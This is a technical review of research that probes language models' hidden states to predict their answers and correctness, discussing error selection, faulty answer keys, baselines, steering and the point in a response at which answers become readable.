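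Even a task with only two answer options can give good evidence if the model makes enough mistakes. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one of the models Cox and colleagues tested, answered only 67.2% of questions about anachronisms correctly. Suppose that half of the questions contained an anachronism and that all the errors were wrong answers rather than responses the researchers couldn't parse. A probe that perfectly detected the correct answer, and nothing else, would then predict the model's own answers with an AUROC of about 0.67 if the errors were split evenly between the two options, and about 0.80 if they all went to one. The actual probe reached 0.988, so it must have detected more than the correct answer, though it may have been detecting features of the question that mislead the model.

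### When the key is wrong

A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong, so a model that answers correctly can appear to have made a mistake. For example, if a model disagrees with the key on 30 of 1,000 questions but is right on 20 of them, the errors in the key lower its measured accuracy by only 2 points, from 99% to 97%. But those 20 questions make up two thirds of the model's apparent errors, which should be the questions used to test whether the probe reads the model's own answer or the correct one.

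A perfect reader of the correct answer would then match the model's own answer on 20 of the 30 apparent errors, or 67%, instead of none, and look like a fairly good own-answer probe. In general, if a share $k$ of all questions have faulty keys on which the model is right, and the model makes real mistakes on a share $e$, the spurious share of apparent errors is

$$\frac{k}{k+e}.$$

If $k$ is 2%, this is 17% when the model really errs on 10% of questions, 67% when it errs on 1%, and 95% when it errs on 0.1%. A benchmark therefore becomes less suitable as models improve.

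Answer keys can also go out of date. TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, includes a question about which countries have people who work more hours than Mexicans, and the answer could change from one year to the next. Some questions, such as TruthfulQA's "Are you conscious?", have no settled answer.

A researcher can find the faulty keys that matter most without checking the whole benchmark. In the illustrative case, checking the 30 apparent errors by hand would find all 20. It would miss questions where the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, but the only effect is that the test leaves out some real errors. The researcher should also remove ambiguous questions, because they have no single correct answer to compare with the model's. Faulty keys affect which questions count as errors, but never what an own-answer probe learns.

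### Questions the model has seen before

Public benchmarks may be in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question and its answer will make fewer mistakes, and its hidden state may contain the correct answer because the model recognises the wording. A probe for the correct answer would then detect recall instead of calculation. The model may also have memorised an error in the answer key, in which case its wrong answer is scored as correct.

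Replacing a problem's numbers makes it much less likely that the model has seen the exact question. Sun and colleagues did this with the addition problems in GSM8K. Changing the numbers can also produce useful errors. Suppose the training data included the apple problem with 240 apples, 60 of them bad. The researcher changes 240 to 540, which makes the correct answer 480, and the model still answers 180. That answer is far from 480 and doesn't appear in the new question, so a probe can't copy it from there. But recognising the wording could bring 180 into the hidden state even when the model is about to answer 480. The test therefore also needs altered versions of memorised problems that the model solves correctly.

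### Keeping near-copies together

Near-copies of a question can leak information from the training set to the test set, just as states from the same response can. Dong and colleagues made extra examples by cutting responses off partway and kept each original and its shortened copies on the same side of the split.

Questions built from one template also need to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Suppose a researcher makes 50 versions of the apple problem by changing the numbers, and the model adds instead of subtracting in nearly all of them. If a random split puts some versions on each side, a probe that predicts the operation can learn that this wording goes with adding. It will then be right on the test versions without finding the model's choice in the hidden state. Keeping all 50 versions on one side prevents this shortcut. The number of templates matters more than the number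 of questions, since 200 errors from four templates are much weaker evidence than 200 errors from a hundred templates.

Researchers can split factual questions by topic, so that two wordings of a question about Australia's capital are either both in the training set or both in the test set. A stricter test uses a different dataset, as when Dong and colleagues trained probes on GSM8K and tested them on MATH. A lower score on the new dataset is harder to interpret, because a shortcut the probe relied on may no longer work, or the model may encode the new questions differently.

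## How strong should the model be, and what should it be compared with?

The same benchmark can yield thousands of errors from one model and almost none from another. A weak model makes plenty of mistakes, but many of them are guesses, and when a model guesses, its hidden state may contain no stable answer for a probe to read. A strong model guesses less but makes few mistakes. When Dong and colleagues turned to larger models, they dropped the tasks with right-or-wrong labels because those models were right too often.

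Even a small model can make too few mistakes for an experiment. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies a model with 2.6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, 60.6% of its answers counted as correct when each was limited to 224 tokens, which seemed to leave many errors to study. When the limit was raised to 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be parsed were correct, so many of the apparent mistakes had been unfinished answers. The held-out set then had only 21 wrong answers, fewer than the minimum of 30 fixed in advance. A second attempt with 2,000 problems produced 85 wrong answers out of 1,907.

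Changing the questions is usually easier than changing the model. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) chose datasets on which their models had middling accuracy, so that the probe had enough right and wrong answers to learn from. That is sufficient for a correctness probe, but an own-answer probe also needs the wrong answers to be stable.

### Separating stable mistakes from guesses

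Repeated sampling is a direct way to find stable mistakes. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, they called the error self-consistent. They treated two answers as having the same meaning if a separate language model judged that each implied the other.

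The test is strict, though less so than it looks, because a low temperature favours the most probable answer. At temperature $T$, an answer consisting of a single token with probability $p_i$ is sampled with probability

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At 0.5 this squares the probabilities and rescales them. Here is an illustrative calculation for a wrong answer with only one rival.

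| Original probabilities | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Chance that all 15 samples match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 80% and 20% | 94% | 40% |
| 90% and 10% | 99% | 83% |

The test removes nearly all the cases where the model's top answer is barely ahead, but also many answers that the model gives far more often than any alternative. For an own-answer probe, a researcher could reasonably keep a wrong answer that appears in 13 of the 15 samples.

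Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On SciQ, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The mistakes that disappear with scale are therefore mostly the ones least useful for probing, so a fairly strong model may be a better source of error items than its accuracy suggests. Self-consistent errors must still become rarer as accuracy approaches 100%.

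Faulty answer keys probably explain few of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. If a key is wrong, a model that reliably gives the true answer is marked wrong every time, and two good models should often agree on that answer. But Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen on only 9.6% of those questions.

Like Orgad and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found consistent mistakes harder to recognise from hidden states. They trained correctness probes on the state after the answer, using equal numbers of self-consistent and inconsistent errors. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 for self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 for inconsistent ones. These probes presumably detect uncertainty in part, and that signal is weaker when the model keeps giving the same answer, so an own-answer probe can't rely on it as much in those cases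 either.

Consistency under sampling doesn't show that a mistake follows a rule. A model might give the same wrong birth year for an obscure painter every time without making similar mistakes about other painters. The hidden state may encode that year clearly, but a probe with one class per year would have little to learn from.

### The limits of small open models

Probing requires access to activations, which outside researchers don't have for proprietary models. Most of the experiments discussed so far used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but some groups can run larger ones. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed about 60 hours on A100 graphics processors for their larger models, which had 32 and 70 billion parameters. They spent most of that time collecting activations. Training a probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor.

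Using small models limits what the results establish. Gemma 2 2B makes carrying errors in three-digit addition, but a much stronger model may hardly ever make them, so it might not have the overlapping digit clusters behind those errors. The tasks also have to be easy enough for small models to attempt, which leaves out much of what the strongest models do. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the most consistent correctness signal in their 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested only one model of that size, so either its scale or its training could explain the difference.

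### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether hidden states at the end of a question predict that the model will answer correctly. They averaged the states for questions that the model got right and for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the averages as a direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

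where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the state lies further towards the questions the model got right.

They found this direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression on a separate model's embeddings of the question text, with no access to the hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

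| Test questions | Hidden states | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On TriviaQA, the text-only baseline did better than the hidden-state probe for five of the six models, and a version of the baseline with boosted decision trees did better for all six. The probe's success there is therefore no evidence that the hidden states contain anything the question doesn't reveal. Its transfer to new factual datasets is more impressive, because the text-only baseline lost much more accuracy on them than the probe did.

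The direction that works for trivia transferred well to simple arithmetic but failed on GSM8K, where it classified answers with about 50% accuracy. Directions trained on GSM8K itself reached 65% to 67%, so the states contain some information about success on word problems, but not along the trivia direction.

Question difficulty could explain even the successful transfer. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Almost any model gets these right, so the direction may measure how famous a person is. A text embedding may represent fame less well than the state of a model trained to predict text. A test for information specific to one model therefore needs a better comparison, such as the states of another language model processing the same question.

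### Another model as the baseline

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two sets of maths problems (MATH and GSM1K). They recorded the model's state at the last token of each question, in every fifth layer, and trained a logistic probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then trained probes to predict the same labels from another model's states. For example, they predicted whether Llama would be right from the states of Gemma, Qwen or an embedding model.

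If a model's states contain private information about its chances of success, a probe on those states should predict its success better than the best probe on another model's states. The table gives the difference in AUROC, averaged over layers, with ranges across the datasets of each type.

| Model whose success is predicted | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreement subset | Maths, all questions | Maths, disagreement subset |
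|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Across all questions, only Gemma had an advantage, and only on factual questions. Its states were also good at predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better. Much of the signal came from the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their margin over chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH, but fell to about chance on GSM1K.

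However, these results could hide private information, because any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems. A probe that reads Gemma's chances of success will therefore usually predict Llama's too. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the probes again on disagreement subsets, where one of the two models was right and the other wrong.

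Each model's own states now had a statistically significant advantage on all three factual datasets, but not on maths. The paper reports an advantage of about 5%, meaning that a model's own states closed about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The difference in AUROC was only 0.015 to 0.034.

### The penalty built into the subset

Ashuach and colleagues rightly did not retrain the probes on the disagreement subset, where Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe trained there on Gemma's states could learn to detect that Gemma will fail and then predict that Llama will succeed. It would score well on Llama's answers by using Gemma's private information about its own.

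Training on all questions has the opposite problem. The probe learns that signs of success in Gemma's states usually mean success for Llama, which is always wrong on the disagreement subset. Suppose the models agree on 80% of questions, and a probe on Gemma's states reads Gemma's success perfectly. It will predict Llama's success correctly on 80% of all questions, but on none of the disagreement subset.

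This means that Llama's states could have an advantage without containing any private information. Suppose they reveal only the question's difficulty $d$, and a model with ability $a$ has odds $e^{a-d}$ of being right. If Llama has ability $a$, Gemma has ability $b$ and their successes are independent once difficulty is fixed, then

$$\frac{P(\text{Llama right, Gemma wrong})}{P(\text{Llama wrong, Gemma right})} = \frac{e^{a-d}}{e^{b-d}} = e^{a-b}.$$

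Difficulty cancels out on the disagreement subset, so a probe that reads only difficulty has an AUROC of 0.5 there. Also picking up Gemma's private signs of success lowers a probe's AUROC below 0.5, so the difficulty-only probe scores higher.

The published figures suggest that some probes may have performed barely better than chance. If the probe on a model's own states beats the best external probe by $g$ in AUROC, and this closes a share $s$ of the external probe's distance from a perfect score, then the external probe's AUROC is $1 - g/s$. For Llama on TriviaQA, $g$ is 0.018 and $s$ is 3.5%, which puts the external probe at about 0.49 and the probe on Llama's own states at about 0.50. There is then little sign that Llama's states predicted its success. Across the nine factual comparisons, the probes on a model's own states scored between about 0.50 and 0.57. These scores are averages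 over layers, which lowers them because early layers contributed little.

Real data don't follow the formula exactly, so 0.5 isn't a reliable zero point. The same calculation for Llama on MATH gives about 0.39 for the best external probe and 0.38 for the probe on Llama's own states. Both probes did worse than chance on the problems where the models disagreed, probably because the features that predict success on most problems predicted failure on these.

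The embedding model provides a partial check. It doesn't answer questions, so a probe on its embeddings can't be tracking its success at answering them. Each model's own states beat the best external probe on every factual dataset, so they also beat the embedding model. But an embedding model may just represent the questions less well.

Ashuach and colleagues reply to a related objection, that the questions in the disagreement subset are harder and that this favours a model's own states. They argue that harder questions should hurt all probes about equally, whereas the external probes lost more. This reply addresses the objection about difficulty but not the one about the penalty, because the penalty would also make external probes lose more.

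The null result in maths is more helpful, because if leaving the probes untrained on the subset always produced an advantage, it should have appeared there too. MATH is more informative than GSM1K because it had about 2,500 to 3,000 disagreements per pair of models, while GSM1K had only 142 to 216. This gives each GSM1K AUROC a standard error of at least 0.04, which is too large to detect an advantage of the size found for facts.

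But the penalty arises only if the other model's states contain private information about that model's own success. If success in maths depends only on the problem, as Ashuach and colleagues suggest, there is no such information and so no penalty. The maths result therefore rules out an artefact that would arise in any subject, but it doesn't show whether the advantage for facts comes from information in the target model's states, a penalty on the other model's, or both. Any of these would mean that some model has private information about its factual success, so the broader conclusion is better supported than the claim about each model.

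A fairer test would hold Gemma's result fixed. The researcher would split the questions into those Gemma got right and those it got wrong, then measure how well each probe separates Llama's right answers from its wrong ones within each group. Gemma's success doesn't vary within a group, so a probe gains or loses much less by tracking it. Difficulty would still help, but both probes could use it. This test only regroups existing predictions, so it needs no new training.

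The strength of the comparison model also matters, because a weak one can make ordinary information about a problem look private. When the researchers added Qwen3-32B as another external model, the three smaller models kept an advantage on every factual disagreement subset, though two of the nine differences were no longer significant. On GSM1K, probes on the smaller models' own states now did 0.09 to 0.17 worse than the best external probe.

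### Two answers to the same question

A study can also control for question difficulty without a second model by comparing a right and a wrong answer that one model gives to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this with logic puzzles in which the model must decide from some facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each puzzle four times with random sampling. The correctness probe again used the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of each response.

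On 73 held-out pairs from 43 puzzles, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%. A baseline that used the model's token probabilities and features of the question did so 52% of the time.

The hidden states weren't needed, though, because a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens scored 75%. Timing seems to explain much of the result. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came first in 185, and the probe was right on 76% of those but only 52% of the others. It may have been detecting that the model was close to giving an answer. The effect is also uncertain outside this setting. The probe scored 53% on 253 GSM8K pairs and 57% on 102 pairs of logic answers from another version of the model, both compatible with chance.

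Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to the same question only works if the model sometimes gives each, so it excludes every self-consistent error. The comparison also can't use a hidden state from before the response begins, because both answers start from the same state and any probe would give them the same score.

### From correctness to the answer itself

The probes in all of these experiments predict whether an answer will be right, not what it will be. Mistral 7B, for example, gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. A probe could have predicted this mistake from signs of poor recall, without finding 1892 in the hidden state. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored low along their direction, which suggests that the direction measures something like confidence.

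Conversely, hidden states may encode a model's answer even when they hold no private information about whether that answer will be correct. Ashuach and colleagues found no such private information for maths, yet Sun and colleagues could read the wrong digits that Gemma was about to write. Anyone who reads a problem may be able to tell that a model will probably fail, but have little idea which wrong number it will produce.

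Another model's states can be better for judging correctness. Tan and colleagues fed Qwen2.5-7B's answers to Llama 3.1 70B and trained a probe on the larger model's states. On self-consistent errors in SciQ, that probe had an AUROC of 0.874, against 0.825 for a probe on Qwen's own states. The larger model had the finished answer in its input and may often have been able to answer correctly itself. The comparison doesn't show whether Qwen's states contained the answer before Qwen generated it.

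The same comparisons could test for the answer's content if the labels were the target model's own answers. The most useful questions would then be those that both models get wrong in different ways. In the apple problem, where the correct answer is 180, the target model might answer 300 and the other model 60. A probe trained to predict the target's answer can be scored against all three numbers. If a probe on the other model's states also predicts 300, the target's mistake is probably predictable from the question. If only a probe on the target's states predicts 300, that is much better evidence that those states contain the target's answer.

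Another test would be to compare two sampled responses to the same question that end in different answers, such as 300 and 180. The question, its difficulty and the correct answer are the same for both, so a probe that predicts partway through which response will end in 300 must be using something that arose after the responses diverged. The researcher would still have to show that the text written by then doesn't reveal the final answer.

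## At what point in the response should the state be read?

Suppose a model reasons in writing about the crate of 240 apples, 60 of them bad, and ends by answering 300. A researcher could use a probe to try to predict that answer from the state at the end of the question, halfway through the reasoning, or just before the first digit of the answer. Success at the end of the question suggests that the model was already likely to answer 300 before it wrote anything. The state halfway through reflects the written reasoning as well as the question, so the probe may be picking up "240 + 60" from the text. Predicting the answer just before its first digit is close to reading the output.

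Reading a state partway through also means choosing between two labels, the answer the model would give if stopped there and the answer it finally gives. If the model first works out 300, then notices its mistake and answers 180, a state read just after it reaches 300 would be labeled 300 in the first case and 180 in the second. Researchers have used both kinds of label, and only responses in which the model changes its answer can show which one a probe predicts.

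### Before any reasoning

Cox and colleagues read the state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token of the prompt. Each of their four yes-or-no tasks had 500 training questions and 500 test questions, and the models sampled their responses at a temperature of 0.7. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the researchers used the difference between two average states as the probe's direction, here the averages for "yes" and "no" answers:

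$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(h) = \cos(h, w) = \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}.$$

A higher score $s$ means the state points more towards "yes". This probe consists of only two averages, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. The number in brackets is the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, when it reasoned first instead of answering at once.

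| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 (+4.1) | 0.996 (+2.6) | 0.924 (+9.2) | 0.688 (−0.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 (+0.4) | 0.996 (−1.2) | 0.956 (+11.2) | 0.878 (+24.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 (−10.4) | 0.993 (−0.4) | 0.808 (+7.8) | 0.707 (+3.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 (0.0) | 0.998 (−1.4) | 0.903 (+11.2) | 0.690 (+10.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 (+11.8) | 0.998 (−0.6) | 0.961 (+7.4) | 0.778 (+10.2) |

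The probes did best on anachronisms and social norms, where reasoning changed accuracy by only about a point on average. One anachronism question has a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. A model can judge that sentence as soon as it has read it, so we should expect the state at the end of the prompt to encode the answer. The probes' high scores on such questions may show only that the questions need no written reasoning. We can't infer much from them about whether the model settles its answer in advance on questions that do need it.

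The table only partly supports the idea that the models work out their answers to logical deduction questions as they write. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports (9.4 points on average) as on logical deduction (9.7), yet the average AUROC was 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on logical deduction. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and had the highest AUROC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B may often have been guessing, since its accuracy was 62% on a yes-or-no task, and guessing would also keep its AUROC low.

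### Can the reasoning still change the answer?

Even when a probe can read the model's answer before the reasoning begins, the reasoning may still change it. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and replaced the reasoning with a version that implied the opposite answer. This flipped 52% to 78% of the answers on anachronisms but only 10% to 38% on social norms, although the probes were nearly perfect on both tasks.

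The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, so that the model had to answer without it. At most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, three models changed 2% or fewer of their answers, even though the probe's AUROC was only about 0.7 for each. These models could apparently reach the same answers without the reasoning, so a weak probe result at the colon doesn't show that they needed it. They may compute the answer only when the prompt asks for it, by looking back at the question from a later token. (A model with a strong habit of answering "yes" would also change few answers.)

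The last experiment tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of the direction to its state at every token after the prompt:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. For every model and task, the probe's direction flipped more answers than the random vectors did. The margin was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random vectors had less effect on these larger models. With strong pushes, the flip rate for random vectors tended to level off near 50%, as we would expect if the vectors had reduced the model to guessing.

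So the direction affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the answer was settled at the colon. The intervention left the state at the colon unchanged and altered every later one, including the states from which the model wrote its final choice. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect may have come from changing that choice directly. A better test would change only the state at the colon, then let the model write its reasoning without further intervention.

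A language model acting as judge classified a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. In 47, the new answer followed from false premises, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The 47 suggest that steering affected the answer specifically, because their reasoning remained coherent, whereas the 108 look more like general damage.

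These results also may not extend to models trained to reason at length. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, the AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering along the probe's direction flipped barely more answers than steering with the random vectors.

### How readability changes as the text grows

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each point in a response, the researchers tried three ways of predicting the letter the model would finally choose. They applied a probe to the hidden states so far. They also cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they showed the text so far to another language model, the monitor, and asked it whether the reasoning had reached a final answer.

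On MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracies rose over the response differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker.

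Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't reveal it. The gap between the probe and the monitor on easy questions fits this description. However, the monitor could reply "N/A" if the reasoning hadn't yet indicated an answer, which discouraged it from solving the question itself. A capable reader could often have predicted the letter from an easy question alone. The gap therefore shows only that the text had not yet stated the answer, not that the hidden states contained something a reader of the question couldn't work out. A strong model also answers most recall questions correctly, so the probe could have succeeded by reading the correct answer rather than the model's own.

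The design of the probe affected the results as much as the position did. Ordinary linear probes on a single token's state stayed near chance at every layer and position. Attention probes succeeded. They learn how much weight to give each token's state, then classify the weighted combination. When a single-token probe fails, the answer may still be readable at another token. An attention probe avoids this problem because it uses all the tokens, but it can also pick up the answer from an earlier token where the text stated it.

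Dong and colleagues found a different pattern when they tracked two of their six properties, which animal a story would introduce and whether the model's answer to a medical question would be right. Probe accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then concentrates on nearby words, and that the growing context finally makes the property clearer. But they reused probes trained on the states at the end of the prompt. If the model encodes the same plan differently once it is writing, those probes would do worse even though the information was still there. Training a new probe at each position would separate these explanations.

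The rise at the end is also hard to interpret. For the stories, Dong and colleagues stopped just before the animal's name, but a phrase such as "a chatty" may already suggest a parrot. For the medical questions, they used the whole response, including the answer.

### Before an intermediate answer appears

Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try again, so one response can contain many answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such responses into chunks that each end with an answer, and trained a probe to predict from the state at the end of each chunk whether that answer was correct. They then tested how early in a chunk a probe could predict whether the coming answer would be right, using MATH problems and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

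The probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% at the halfway point and 74% at 95% of the way through, and it peaked at 79% near the end. Most of the improvement came in the first and last tenths. About 77% of this model's MATH chunks ended in a correct answer. If the proportion was similar at each position, a probe that always predicted "right" would have beaten the trained probe until close to the end. However, the AUROC, which the imbalance doesn't inflate, reached 0.84 at the end of the chunk, so the hidden states there do carry information about whether the answer is correct.

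The early signal could also come from the model's previous answers. The test set had about seven answers per problem, so most chunks began after the model had stated at least one answer. Many chunks open with a phrase such as "double-check", and a check often confirms the previous answer. A probe at the start of such a chunk could predict whether the next answer will be right by detecting whether the previous one was.

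### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut each response after every sentence in turn, ended the reasoning there and made the model answer. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the model's top answer token after $i$ sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

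$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

The definition alone doesn't guarantee a sharp transition, because every response has a largest rise. But for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of maths, logic and science questions, Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

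The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole response and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model gave its original answer 95% of the time. This comparison is biased towards their conclusion that the later text has little effect, because in the second case the model still had the earlier reasoning intact. Changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text could still affect the answer.

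Scalena and colleagues gave each sentence one of three labels: no confident answer yet, a confident answer that the model later abandoned, or the final answer. They trained attention probes on MATH-500 to predict these labels. On that dataset, the probes detected the boundary at or shortly after the right sentence in 92% of responses for GPT-OSS 20B, 98% for Qwen3-14B and 62% for Gemma. They found the exact sentence in 27%, 4% and 15% of responses, respectively.

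These labels don't fully separate commitment from correctness. The researchers left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, as well as responses that didn't raise its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. Most of the remaining responses must have ended with the correct answer. So the "final answer" was usually correct and an abandoned answer was usually wrong, and the probe could have learned to detect correctness instead of commitment.

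Still, abandoned answers could ease the shortage of error items in capable models, because they are confident wrong answers from a model that can eventually get the question right. They also tend to recur. When GPT-OSS 20B answered the same MATH-500 problem several times, the sets of abandoned answers in two responses typically overlapped by 71%. A researcher could stop the response at a point where the model would give an answer it later abandons, use that answer as the label, and test whether the probe predicts it or the correct one. Demanding an answer may make the model commit when it would have kept reasoning, so the label is only what the model answers if stopped. The bigger problem is that the text has often stated the abandoned answer by then.

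### When the text contains the answer

Once the response has stated its answer, any later state can encode that answer just because the model has read its own text. The usual remedy is to cut the response before it first states the answer, but earlier text may already imply it. Asked where Sammy might go to find people, one model wrote that "he would go to a populated area" before choosing option B, "populated areas". Cutting just before the letter would leave the answer in the text.

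Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, measured how much the text reveals. They gave one model's written reasoning to either the same model or a different one, which then had to answer the question. In one pairing, the answering model got 49.9% of 1,500 exam questions right without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Removing every sentence that declared the answer changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point in the configuration they tested. With all the words of the reasoning in random order, accuracy was still 69.6%. When they removed text from the end, accuracy declined gradually, so no single cut would remove the clues and leave most of the reasoning intact.

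They measured accuracy against the answer key, so their results show that the text helps a reader find the *correct* answer. A probe for the model's own answer needs a similar test on items the model gets wrong, to check whether a reader of the text so far can predict the particular wrong answer the model will give.

Every position therefore needs a text-only baseline. *Knowing Before Saying*, by Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), provides one for correctness probes. They trained one classifier on the model's hidden states and another on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that received only the text. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so chance was 50%. Each cell of the table gives the text-only classifier's accuracy first, then the hidden-state probe's.

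| Model and questions | Before the response | After 90% of it | After all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, olympiad problems | 69.1% / 76.4% | 67.1% / 73.8% | 66.9% / 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, algebra (AQuA) | 53.5% / 60.0% | 51.7% / 65.7% | 50.6% / 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra (AQuA) | 60.1% / 64.7% | 68.1% / 67.4% | 71.8% / 80.2% |

On the olympiad problems, most of the probe's margin over chance was available from the question's text, and including the response improved neither classifier. For Mistral on algebra, the probe had no advantage from 60% to 90% of the way through the response, then gained nearly 13 points in the last tenth, where the answer usually appears. Reporting only the final 80.2% would hide how late the improvement came.

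But BERT handles mathematical text poorly, so a fairer baseline would again use the states of another strong language model given the same question and partial response.

### Difficulty and length

Early signals of success may also reflect how difficult the problem is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B solve 750 easy and 750 hard MATH problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. But the model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a probe that detected only a problem's group would have scored about 0.77. When David scored the groups separately, the AUROC fell to 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. Separate scoring removes much of the effect of difficulty that remains when a dataset has equal numbers of easy and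 hard problems, although problems within a group still differ in difficulty.

Problem difficulty also distorts comparisons between positions in the response. David's probe appeared to get worse at later positions, but the set of responses had changed. All 1,500 responses had at least four tokens, while only 566 had at least 512, and most of those were on hard problems. A fair comparison uses the same questions at every position.

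Those 566 responses had also reached the length limit. About 620 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, so many of the wrong answers may have been unfinished. In that case, the probe was partly predicting whether the model would reach the limit.

### Questions that need written steps and questions that don't

Because easy questions can be answerable before any reasoning, a probing task should include both questions that need written steps and questions that don't. A researcher can sort them by asking each question twice, once with reasoning and once without. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia either way, the question needs no written steps for that model. A multi-stage word problem probably does need them if the model's answer usually changes when it has to respond at once. (Researchers dispute whether models compute the sub-answers to such problems before writing them.)

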